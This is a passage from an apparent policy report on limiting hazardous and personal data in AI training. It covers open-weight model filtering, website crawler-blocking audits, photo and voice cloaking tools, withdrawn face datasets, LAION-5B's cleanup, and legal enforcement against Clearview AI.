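Some readers disagreed. One had seen few open-weight developers discuss filtering at all and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. Neither OpenAI nor Moonshot did. OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on the capabilities of the fine-tuned model, and Moonshot based its decision on how its model compared with others. O'Brien may be more concerned with how the public understands such announcements, since people who see only a headline about reduced hacking ability won't learn that the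 model still solves 81% of the tasks.

He wants developers to invest in methods that stop an open-weight model from learning a hazardous subject later, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies documents about it. He believes the obstacle is a lack of scientific understanding, which scaling up known techniques won't overcome.

### Different choices for closed and open-weight models

Anthropic and Moonshot could agree on all the evidence and still reasonably make different decisions. Suppose that other safeguards already prevent a share $e$ of the potential harm, that filtering would prevent a share $f$ of the rest, and that attackers responsible for a share $r$ of what filtering would prevent manage to undo it. Then:

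$$\text{Extra harm prevented}=(1-e)\,f\,(1-r)$$

As an example with invented numbers, if $f$ is 50%, a closed developer's classifiers already prevent 95% of the harm, and nobody outside can retrain the model, then filtering prevents another 2.5%. An open-weight developer has no classifiers that attackers can't remove, so $e$ is close to zero. Even if attackers responsible for 80% of the harm undo the filter, it still prevents 10%. Both developers lose the same legitimate science, but filtering prevents four times as much harm for the open-weight developer.

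The comparison depends on $r$. If $r$ rises to 96%, filtering prevents only 2% of the harm from the open-weight model, less than it prevents from the closed one. Restoring the small models in published experiments took so few resources that a figure this high is plausible for skilled attackers with good data, though probably not for novices. An open-weight developer also can't correct a misjudgment of $r$ after release. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the growing cyber capability of open models a "persistent and irreversible" misuse risk, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

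This is a reason to delay releasing a model's weights, which can't be undone. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, a company that has released two open-weight models, recommends releasing models in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. A developer following that advice could keep a filtered model on its own servers while its staff try to undo the filtering, as OpenAI did with refusals. The staff should also use the removed documents in these attempts, which OpenAI did not do.

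## Measurements of crawler blocking and of altered photos and recordings

People who publish data can try to block automated collectors themselves, without waiting for AI developers to filter the data, or they can alter their photos and recordings to make them less useful to collectors. Researchers have measured crawler blocking in some detail, but mostly on sites that publish text. For photos and recordings, the better evidence comes from laboratory tests of alteration.

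### How websites keep crawlers out

The easiest way for a website's owner to restrict crawlers is to list which ones may visit which pages in a robots.txt file. AI companies publish names for their crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and Common Crawl calls its crawler CCBot. An owner can write rules for each name or one rule for all crawlers. The file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it, and an owner can't write a rule naming a crawler they have never heard of.

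A login wall keeps pages from crawlers that don't have an account, but it also keeps out the search engines and casual readers that most publishers want. It can do a good deal to protect photos. Clearview AI told Canadian regulators that it collects nothing behind privacy settings, so a picture that only friends can see should stay out of its database unless one of them reposts it.

Rate limits cap how much each visitor can download, but a large collector can spread its requests over many internet addresses. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a tool that groups neighbouring addresses and blocks the whole group when its traffic looks automated. The Community Science Institute makes its data public and needed such blocking only because AI crawlers were slowing its server for human visitors.

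Network-level blocking stops a request before it reaches the website. Many sites route their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, which can refuse a visitor based on its name, address or behaviour. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare carries more than 16% of global internet traffic, so its default settings affect far more sites than any single publisher's decision.

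### How many websites opt out

Many sites opted out of AI training within months of OpenAI publishing GPTBot's name in August 2023. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot that month and 578,000 by November.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined archived robots.txt files from 2016 to April 2024 for the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open collections of training text derived from Common Crawl. In the final year, the share of text from sites that fully excluded at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%.

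These figures overstate what any one developer lost, since a site counted as restricted if it excluded even one organisation on the researchers' list. The largest C4 sources excluded OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their text, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's from 13.3% each, and Meta's from 4.1%. On 4.5% of sites, owners trying to exclude Anthropic listed crawler names in the file that the company says are not its own, and omitted the real one.

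Two later audits used much larger samples. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and added a random sample of registered Slovak domains.

| Websites | Date | What the audit counted | Share |
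|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 largest sources of training text (Longpre and colleagues) | 2024 | Full exclusion of an AI-related crawler | 26.5% |
| Random sources of training text (Longpre and colleagues) | 2024 | The same | 3.4% |
| 1,000 most visited sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | 2025 | Full exclusion of GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Million most visited sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | 2025 | The same | 10.6% |
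| Random Slovak domains (Lawenda) | 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 4.3% |
| German sites listed by Common Crawl (Lawenda) | 2026 | The same | 0.7% |

A quarter of the biggest sites opt out of crawling, and very few of the others do. The audits count slightly different things, but the share found in each depends mostly on which sites the researcher looked at.

Lawenda also found that on ordinary sites, someone other than the owner had often written the opt-out. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, disallows AI training by default, and this setting produced 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. Most small publishers evidently keep the default setting. Across the companies studied, opt-outs that were on by default appeared on 60% to 95% of customers' sites, while those that owners had to switch on appeared on at most 2.1%.

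The Slovak sample exposed a bias in how researchers count. Sites that appear in Common Crawl's lists opted out at a rate of 2.94%, compared with 4.30% for the random sample as a whole. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that excludes its crawler tends to drop off the list. Anyone who measures opt-outs from that list will miss about a third of them:

$$\frac{4.30-2.94}{4.30}\approx 32\%$$

### Which crawlers comply

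The best-known training crawlers seem to obey robots.txt. Liu et al. (2025) tested this on websites they controlled, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite their work among the evidence that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. Compliance is worse among tools that fetch pages to answer a user's question. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts Cloudflare's finding in August 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search company, was using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had excluded its declared crawler.

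A website owner may not be able to tell which crawlers to block. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed each visiting crawler a different set of facts. If one crawler was shown that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles, a chatbot's answer about where she came from revealed which crawler had supplied the information. Of 18 chatbots, 10 repeated facts shown only to search engine crawlers. Several others relied on visitors that looked like ordinary browsers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi appeared to rotate through many such identities.

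Even if a site's owner blocks every AI crawler by name, the site's content can therefore still reach a chatbot through Google or Brave. To prevent that, the owner would have to remove the site from the search engines as well, and few businesses can do without search traffic.

### Blocking by network providers

In July 2025 Cloudflare began asking owners of new domains whether they wanted its network to block AI crawlers. It also offers to maintain a robots.txt file for its customers, and Cloudflare (2025) said in September that more than 3.8 million domains used this service.

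Blocking has reduced how many sites crawlers reach. Cloudflare, which sells the blocking service, reported that GPTBot visited 28.97% of the websites it protects, down from 35.46% a year earlier, although the crawler was making many more requests. For Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, the share fell from over 40% to 9.37%. These figures cover only sites the crawlers visited, so they don't show how many others the crawlers could have entered if they had tried.

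In 2026 Cloudflare introduced separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents acting for a user (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026) described a plan to block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertising from 15 September. Crawlers that serve several purposes, such as Google's, would face the strictest rule that applied to any of their purposes. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reported in August that domains funded by advertising now disallow training by default. On 15 September, Cloudflare announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and remain in search results (*Have it both ways*, 2026).

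Outsiders can't easily tell how many sites these defaults cover. In October 2026 Lawenda found Cloudflare's managed robots.txt file on only 0.32% to 2.09% of the sites that use its network, depending on the country, but the files he collected don't show blocking done inside the network.

The new default can also do only a limited amount for dual-use data because it depends on a page carrying advertising. It suits newspapers and recipe sites, but misses family homepages with photos of the children and most university lecture notes, which have no advertising.

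Network-level blocks stop more than robots.txt does, but mainly when the visitor is easy to recognise. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared eight crawler configurations. An automated version of the Chromium browser was refused on 21.6% of the internal pages served by Cloudflare and 4.3% of other internal pages. On the Cloudflare pages, a variant of the same browser was refused 1.7% of the time, and AI agents 0.5% to 1.0%. Refusals were rare on a site's first page but common on later ones, so a test that loads only homepages would underestimate blocking.

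### Whether the blocked sites hold faces, voices or hazard knowledge

News organisations block AI crawlers more often than other kinds of site do. In Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), 64% of newspaper sites had a rule blocking at least one named AI crawler, compared with 25% of music sites and 24% of visual art sites. Zyte sells scraping services and so has an interest in the subject, but other counts support its finding about newspapers. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from a press standards body, found that 41.3% of the sites it crawled exclude Common Crawl. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample, more than 14% of news and politics sites excluded GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites. The Czech and Slovak opt-outs come mostly from online shops. Neither news articles nor shop listings are an obvious source of hazardous knowledge,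 though newspapers do publish many photos of named people.

A website's robots.txt file may not cover the photos shown on the site, because the image files often sit on another company's server. A photographer can exclude every crawler from her own site while her pictures remain available from the host that delivers them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. CommonPool's makers extracted the address of each image file from Common Crawl's copies of web pages and disregarded the page on which the image appeared. Among English-language samples from the 50 largest image sources, 60% came from hosts whose terms of service prohibit scraping.

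CommonPool contains links rather than pictures, so each user has to download the images from their hosts. In its smallest version, 9.8 million of 12.8 million links still worked. Removing a photo from its host therefore protects it from people who download such a collection later, but not from anyone who already downloaded the photo.

No audit has measured how much recorded speech is blocked from crawlers. Podcasts and video platforms supply most of the varied speech used for voice cloning. But in the *MegaTTS 3* experiments, training on a third as much speech barely lowered voice similarity, so a block covering a quarter of all public speech would hardly be noticeable in the finished system.

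The nearest measurement for hazard knowledge concerns educational text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a training collection chosen for its educational quality, and found that over 20% of the text gathered before 2024 came from sites that now exclude Common Crawl from those same pages. That is a substantial share, but technical facts usually appear in more than one place. If a fraction $b$ of sites block a crawler, and a fact appears on $n$ sites that decide independently, the chance that the crawler misses it altogether is:

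$$P(\text{missed})=b^{\,n}$$

With $b=0.2$, a fact on one site has a 20% chance of being missed, and a fact on five sites has about a 0.03% chance. Sites' blocking decisions aren't independent, because journals from one publisher share a policy, so the true figure for five sites is higher. The calculation still shows why blocking by a minority of sites works better for unique material, such as a reporter's investigation, than for textbook microbiology. Scientific archives also distribute many papers in bulk, so a crawler doesn't need to visit the journals for those.

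Anna, whose photo a stranger took in the street, has the same problem. If five sites show her picture, a face search company can get it from any one that doesn't block its crawler.

### Effects on archives, researchers and small developers

Sites that block AI companies often block other organizations too. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, sites that excluded any of the tracked crawlers also excluded Common Crawl in 83.4% of cases and the Internet Archive in 32.3%. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them on subjects unrelated to AI.

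Researchers who study the web with their own crawlers lose data too. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports soft blocks on 7% to 15% of 10,000 websites visited with four browser configurations, and attributes 82% of those blocks to bot detection. The losses depend on which company serves a site, so a sample can become skewed without the researcher noticing. Of the measurement papers surveyed, 83% did not report how many sites had blocked their crawlers.

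Crawler blocking probably hurts small developers more than large ones, because small developers tend to rely on Common Crawl, while a large company can run its own crawler or pay for access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its competitors, which they attribute to licensing deals. Nobody has measured how much blocking affects the quality of small developers' models.

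The share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the broader collection from which FineWeb-Edu is selected. But the share that counted as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, so there is no sign yet of a general loss of useful material.

### Altering photos to mislead face recognition

Instead of hiding a photo, a publisher can change it too slightly for people to notice but enough to mislead a face recognition model. Shan, Wenger and colleagues published the best-known tool, *Fawkes*, in 2020. For a photo $x$ of Anna, it finds a small change $\delta$ that moves the photo's vector towards that of a different person's photo $t$:

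$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(t)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{visible change}\le\rho$$

The limit $\rho$ keeps the picture looking normal. If a company builds Anna's entry from altered photos, the entry is in the wrong place, so a stranger's unaltered snapshot of her lands somewhere else and the search fails. Anna doesn't need to know which extractor the company uses, because networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. However, most of the photos in the database need to be altered.

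In early tests, *Fawkes* prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and more than 80% of the time when the company also had some unaltered photos. It worked in every test against commercial services of the time. *LowKey*, from 2021, moves a photo's vector away from its original position and accounts for the cropping and processing that a real system performs. It cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's face recognition to below 1%.

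Those tests used the services as they were at the time. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied what happens when companies later change their systems. A company that knew nothing about the tools could switch to a newer extractor and recognise people in photos that had defeated older ones. A company that set out to defeat the tools, which anyone can download, could train a model that largely ignored the changes and could detect which photos had been altered.

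Fawkes's developers reported in early 2021 that an update to Microsoft's service had made the tool less effective, and they released a stronger version. People could use it on new photos, but it did nothing for the pictures they had already posted. By then, over 500,000 people had downloaded the tool.

Old, unprotected photos are another weakness. *FoggySight* addressed this by having volunteers post altered photos of themselves as decoys, which crowd the target's correct matches out of the search results. This could help someone whose unaltered photos are already in a database, but it needs many volunteers and is as vulnerable to a new feature extractor as *Fawkes* is.

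### Spoiling photos as training data

A platform might instead alter all the photos it hosts so that nobody can train a good model on them. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for companies that want to show users' photos without helping competitors.

A network learns by following gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight to reduce its errors. The method chooses changes $\Delta$ to the photos $S$ so that the gradient from the altered photos points the same way as one that would make the network wrong about the originals. It does this by minimising:

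$$1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \ell'(S),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(S+\Delta)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual measure of error, and $\ell'$ is a reversed measure that rewards wrong answers. A network trained on the altered photos in effect learns to fail on normal ones.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 categories, accuracy dropped from 65.7% to 37.6% when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, and to 27.5% when it could change by up to 16. On a smaller collection, accuracy dropped from 93.2% to 36.8%, whereas random noise of the same strength reduced it only to 90.5%. Blurring the photos or adding noise during training did not restore accuracy.

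These are large effects, but a network that is right 27.5% of the time across 1,000 categories has still learned a lot. The method also assumes that all the photos the collector has were altered. One person who alters an album can't spoil a training set of millions, and would gain as little as if they had removed their photos from the set. A platform could do better, but only if it altered every photo before anyone scraped it. Fowl and colleagues note that face recognition is a harder target than ordinary image classification, because developers usually train the feature extractor on people other than those it will later identify.

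### Altering recordings to prevent voice cloning

Voice protection tools add a faint disturbance $\delta$ to a recording $x$ that someone might use to clone the speaker's voice, so that the cloning system extracts the characteristics of a different voice. The tools try to move a speaker model's output $g(x+\delta)$ far from $g(x)$ while the recording still sounds like its speaker to a human listener. Yu, Zhai and Zhang's *AntiFake* (2023) reported a protection rate above 95% against five speech synthesis systems.

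Platforms compress the recordings people post, and an imitator may clean up the sound before cloning the voice. Fan, Chen and colleagues tested such cleaning in *De-AntiFake* (2025). Existing methods removed much of the disturbance added to protect the voice but left distortions that made the clones worse. A method designed for the purpose recovered more of the original voice. *VocalBridge* (2026) improved on earlier cleaning methods and did not need a transcript of the recording.

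Protection may still stop a casual imitator who uploads a clip to a commercial service and gives up when the result sounds wrong. It is a poor defence against someone willing to process the clip first, and others can package a cleaning method into a program that requires no skill to use.

Incomplete coverage is as much of a problem as weak protection. A few seconds of speech are enough to imitate a voice, so a person would have to protect every recording of their voice, including those that friends and employers post. An imitator can also phone the person and record the call.

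### Protecting once against every later collector

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues regard the basic flaw in altering photos as one of timing. The publisher has to choose an alteration before posting, and it then has to work against every model built later. A collector can keep the file and try again each year. In most areas of computer security, a defender can respond to a new attack with an update, but a publisher can't update a photo that someone else has already saved.

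The same holds for recordings and, to a lesser extent, for blocking. A site that tightens its rules can keep its new pages from a crawler, which matters for news because news loses value quickly. It matters less for a face, a voice or a laboratory method, which may be as useful to a collector in ten years as it is today. FineWeb-Edu still contains text from sites that now refuse Common Crawl.

Seiden and colleagues measured how long such copies last in chatbots. After their 20 websites had been open to all crawlers for two months, they took half of them offline and used robots.txt to exclude every crawler from the rest. They asked the chatbots about the sites one and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned facts from both groups of sites, and only Duck.ai stopped returning anything from either group. Search engines may eventually drop pages they can no longer visit, so a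 test longer than two weeks might find fewer chatbots returning the facts. Blocking crawlers from a site's first day might also have worked better, because there would have been no earlier copy to return.

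## What happened after datasets were withdrawn and scrapers were penalised

Blocking a crawler does not remove the copies it has already made. Some dataset makers have therefore withdrawn material after publishing it, and regulators have ordered companies to delete what they scraped. The evidence comes from a few cases, mostly in face recognition, so it can show what happened to a particular dataset or company but not how well such remedies work on average.

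### Tracing withdrawn datasets through research papers

In spring 2019, after critical reports by Adam Harvey and the Financial Times, the makers of two face and person datasets took them offline. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity photos from search engines, and DukeMTMC was surveillance footage of students at Duke University. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined whether researchers then stopped using them, and included Labeled Faces in the Wild, which remained available, for comparison.

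They first listed the derivatives they could find of each dataset, including models trained on it. They then used an academic search service to collect papers that cited a dataset or one of its derivatives. One of them read a sample of 946 papers and recorded whether each had used the data or only mentioned it. The sample included about a fifth of the papers that cited the two withdrawn datasets.

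| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Copies of the original still online | Yes | None found |
| Derivative datasets still online | 5 | 2 |
| Collections of trained models still online | 20 | None found |

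If the samples are representative, the 2020 papers contained about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers looked almost entirely at published research and kept finding derivatives missing from their list.

These counts show that use continued, but not whether the withdrawals reduced it. The numbers for 2020 might have been higher without the withdrawals. Some of the 2020 papers may also describe experiments that began before the withdrawals, because research often takes a year or more to be published. A count of projects that started in 2021 or later would be better evidence that researchers were ignoring a withdrawal they knew about.

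### Why the data remained available

MS-Celeb-1M was back online within weeks of its withdrawal. According to *Microsoft Celeb*, the complete files appeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, in June 2019. By 10 June people had downloaded them 44 times, and computers in at least nine countries were sharing them. That October, a face recognition competition at a major conference, with prizes from Huawei and another company, offered a 25-gigabyte download of faces cropped from the dataset. In November, a paper by Microsoft researchers described training on MS-Celeb-1M, and their project published a smaller version of the dataset.

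DukeMTMC's original files disappeared, as far as Peng and colleagues could tell, but most researchers did not need them. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier study by the same team, reports that 135 papers had used the data since June 2019. At least 116 (86%) had used a derivative. The most popular derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, contains pictures of people cropped from the videos. Researchers use it to develop systems that recognise the same person on different cameras.

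Making a derivative like this takes little work because the filming and labelling are already done. The new version can also serve a purpose the original's makers did not intend. DukeMTMC's makers said they had never worked on face recognition. During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone else pasted masks onto the photos in Labeled Faces in the Wild, producing a dataset for recognising people who cover their faces.

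Trained models are even harder to withdraw. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, Peng and colleagues found 21 collections of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still there after the dataset was withdrawn. Someone who downloads such a model can use it to recognise faces without having the photos. For example, Dulhanty and Wong's 2020 experiment on inclusion in training data used a model trained on a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M.

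Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution. But only three of the 21 model collections had a similar restriction, and the other 18 allowed commercial use. It is unclear whether a dataset's licence applies to a model trained on it. When someone asked about models trained on ImageNet, another non-commercial dataset, a representative of the software project PyTorch replied that the weights "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use". Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions of this kind, which they treat as anecdotal evidence.

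### What a better withdrawal would have required

Withdrawing a dataset can work by cutting off access or by persuading researchers that they should stop using it. Microsoft and DukeMTMC's creators did little to persuade them. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and left only filler text on the website. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly, but not on the dataset's page, which stopped loading. A student who found a copy of either dataset in 2020 could easily have missed that anything was wrong with it. The licences had also disappeared from the official sites, so the student could not have checked the original terms there.

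Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset makers:

- state clearly that they have withdrawn a dataset and why;
- display that notice wherever copies or derivatives remain available;
- keep the licence and documentation online permanently;
- specify from the start whether the licence covers derivatives and trained models.

They also want conferences to ask researchers which datasets they used and whether any had been withdrawn. The citation habits they found would make this difficult. None of the 38 datasets they checked had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 sampled papers listed where to get the data.

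These measures would mostly influence researchers who want to publish and care about their reputation. Peng and colleagues accept that the measures would not stop malicious users. For risky data, they suggest that dataset makers review each access request. This is probably their most useful proposal for dual-use data, because the makers would know who had copies before anything went wrong. Reviewing requests would also make the dataset less useful to everyone else, and dataset makers told the team that dataset work was already undervalued.

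### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

LAION-5B was much larger than either of these datasets. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images with captions. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. They found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline.

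In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. Child protection organisations had supplied lists of known illegal links and digital fingerprints of images, so LAION could find matches without anyone looking at the pictures. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million.

LAION handled this better than the makers of the face datasets handled theirs. It explained the problem, gave users a replacement, and published information that let other people remove the same entries from their own copies, though they had to choose to do so. Because LAION-5B contained only links, removing an entry left the image online unless the website hosting it took it down.

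Cleaning the list also did not change models that developers had already trained. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight image generator, was trained on part of LAION-5B. The Stanford researchers recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards against producing abuse images. Runway, which had released the model, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024. By then, many people had downloaded it and built other models from it.

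Retraining on clean data might not have removed the dangerous ability either. The Stanford researchers thought the illegal images had probably influenced the models, but they also thought a model could combine subjects it had learned separately from legal images. Removing the illegal images from a dataset is justified regardless, because possessing and distributing them is illegal and harms the victims.

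### European fines that Clearview AI has not paid

Clearview AI has faced more enforcement over scraped data than almost any other company. European regulators relied mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which can apply to a foreign company that monitors people in Europe. The table also includes the British case, which was brought under a nearly identical law.

| Country | Decision | Penalty | Result |
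|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million and a deletion order | No known payment |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million and a deletion order | Unpaid in September 2024 |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million and a deletion order, then €5.2 million | First fine unpaid, no proof of deletion |
| Austria | 2023 | An order to erase one person's data | No known compliance |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million and four orders | No known payment |
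| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million and a deletion order | Under appeal |

The EDPB, which coordinates European privacy regulators, reports in *Facial recognition* that France's regulator gave Clearview two months to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied. SecurityWeek reported that the regulator had threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2023 the regulator imposed €5.2 million, equal to 52 days, because Clearview had not obeyed the order. Several news reports wrongly describe this as a penalty for not paying the original fine.

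The Dutch regulator went further, fining Clearview €30.5 million. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the regulator's findings, which include that Clearview processed biometric data without a legal basis and ignored two people who asked what data it held on them. The regulator threatened up to €5.1 million in further penalties if the violations continued. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* quotes the regulator as saying that Clearview had not objected to the decision and so could no longer appeal. The regulator also warned that it might hold the company's directors personally liable.

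Clearview says the GDPR does not apply to it, and told reporters that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). This also helps explain why regulators have had such trouble collecting fines, since there may be no bank account or office in Europe for them to seize, and American courts generally do not enforce fines imposed by foreign governments. In September 2024, the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that Clearview had not paid the French or Greek fines (*AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning*).

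The EU fines against Clearview total €95.7 million (about $105 million), nearly half of what the company was worth in January 2024. A mediator in a US lawsuit said Clearview could not have paid a judgment even in the tens of millions. The fines might well have bankrupted the company if European regulators had been able to collect them.

The privacy group noyb therefore turned to criminal law in October 2025, asking Austrian prosecutors to investigate Clearview and its managers under a provision that makes some data protection violations a crime. The managers could be imprisoned if convicted. Criminal cases also allow EU-wide measures against individuals, which would make it risky for Clearview's executives to visit Europe. But prosecutors would first have to take up the case, and even a conviction would not by itself delete any photos.

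### The British appeal

The UK is the only European country where Clearview has challenged a decision in court. In May 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling in October 2025. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The court does not appear to have issued a judgment yet.

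*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three disputed points, relying on a court filing by Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. UK law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The court therefore has to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people when it collects and indexes their photos. Privacy International argues that Clearview loses if the court decides that it does.

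If it does not, the Commissioner can still win by showing that Clearview's work relates to monitoring by its customers. Clearview answers that those customers are foreign governments, whose policing and national security work falls outside UK data protection law. Privacy International replies that governments may have such an exemption, but a private company that sells to them does not.

Even if the Commissioner won outright, Clearview might still not have to delete anything. No court has yet considered whether the fine and order were justified, and the Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide that. More than four years after the order, Clearview has not had to comply.

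Compliance would also be difficult. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview has argued a deletion order could end its business. The company says it stores no names or addresses, so it has no simple way to tell which faces belong to people in the UK. It could remove photos taken from British websites, but that would include tourists and miss British people who appear on American sites. Clearview created this difficulty by building its database this way, so it is a weak excuse, but a regulator would still have to solve it to check compliance.

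### American settlements and a smaller customer base

The penalty that most clearly changed Clearview's business came from a US state law. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) restricts what companies can do with data such as face measurements, even if they computed it from public photos. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under it, and in May 2022 the company agreed never to give private parties access to its database except as BIPA allows, and to let Illinois residents opt out.

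Clearview appears to have complied with the settlement. Its early customers included private companies such as Macy's, but since the settlement at the latest it has served only government agencies and their contractors, according to Hamilton's (2026) opinion for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*. It has since extended its opt-out to other states, including California and Virginia, when new privacy laws required it to.

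Hamilton's opinion concerns a separate set of lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. BIPA allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. An award of $1,000 to each of a million Illinois residents would have come to $1 billion, more than four times Clearview's value. The company could not pay anything close to that, so the lawyers negotiated a claim worth 23% of the company, payable if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a way to recover something from a company with no money.

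The stake was worth $51.75 million at Clearview's estimated value of $225 million. Illinois residents would each have received ten shares of that amount, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If everyone in the country had claimed, most people would have received about 7 cents and Illinois residents about 70 cents, before lawyers' fees. Far fewer people usually claim, so each payment would have been larger.

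The settlement would not have limited Clearview's activities any further. A group of states objected to this and wanted at least a nationwide opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Two class members also objected that victims would profit from the growth of the database they had sued over.

In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit cancelled the settlement because nobody had separately represented the people who were to receive only one share. The judges did not think a fair settlement had to restrict Clearview's business, partly because the ACLU had already obtained the strongest restriction available and partly because the nationwide claims were weak. The case went back to the lower court, so Clearview still has no final settlement with the people in its database.

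### Whether Clearview's service shrank

Legal action hurt Clearview for a time. The ACLU settlement ended sales to private companies, and investment and government contracts dried up during the litigation, according to a court memo that Biometric Update quoted in *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. Critics may also have deterred customers who don't appear in any court record.

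But the service later recovered, at least in size. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) reports that the database held over 30 billion images when Austria issued its order in May 2023. By February 2026, it held more than 60 billion. US immigration enforcement was still spending money on the service in July 2026, according to Cushing and Masnick's *Clearview stories*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt.

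Clearview therefore kept collecting photos but lost one kind of customer. Losing those customers is a real improvement for someone worried about a stalker with access to a shop's security system, but it does little for someone worried about police or immigration agents. BIPA was never likely to help with that second worry much, since it exempts contractors working for state and local agencies.

### The EU's ban on scraping for face databases

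The EU's AI Act is more specific. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage. Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Under the GDPR, a regulator has to examine why a company collects data and whether it has a legal basis. The new ban removes that step for a database like Clearview's, because collecting the photos in that way is itself a violation. The ban applies to police forces as well as companies.

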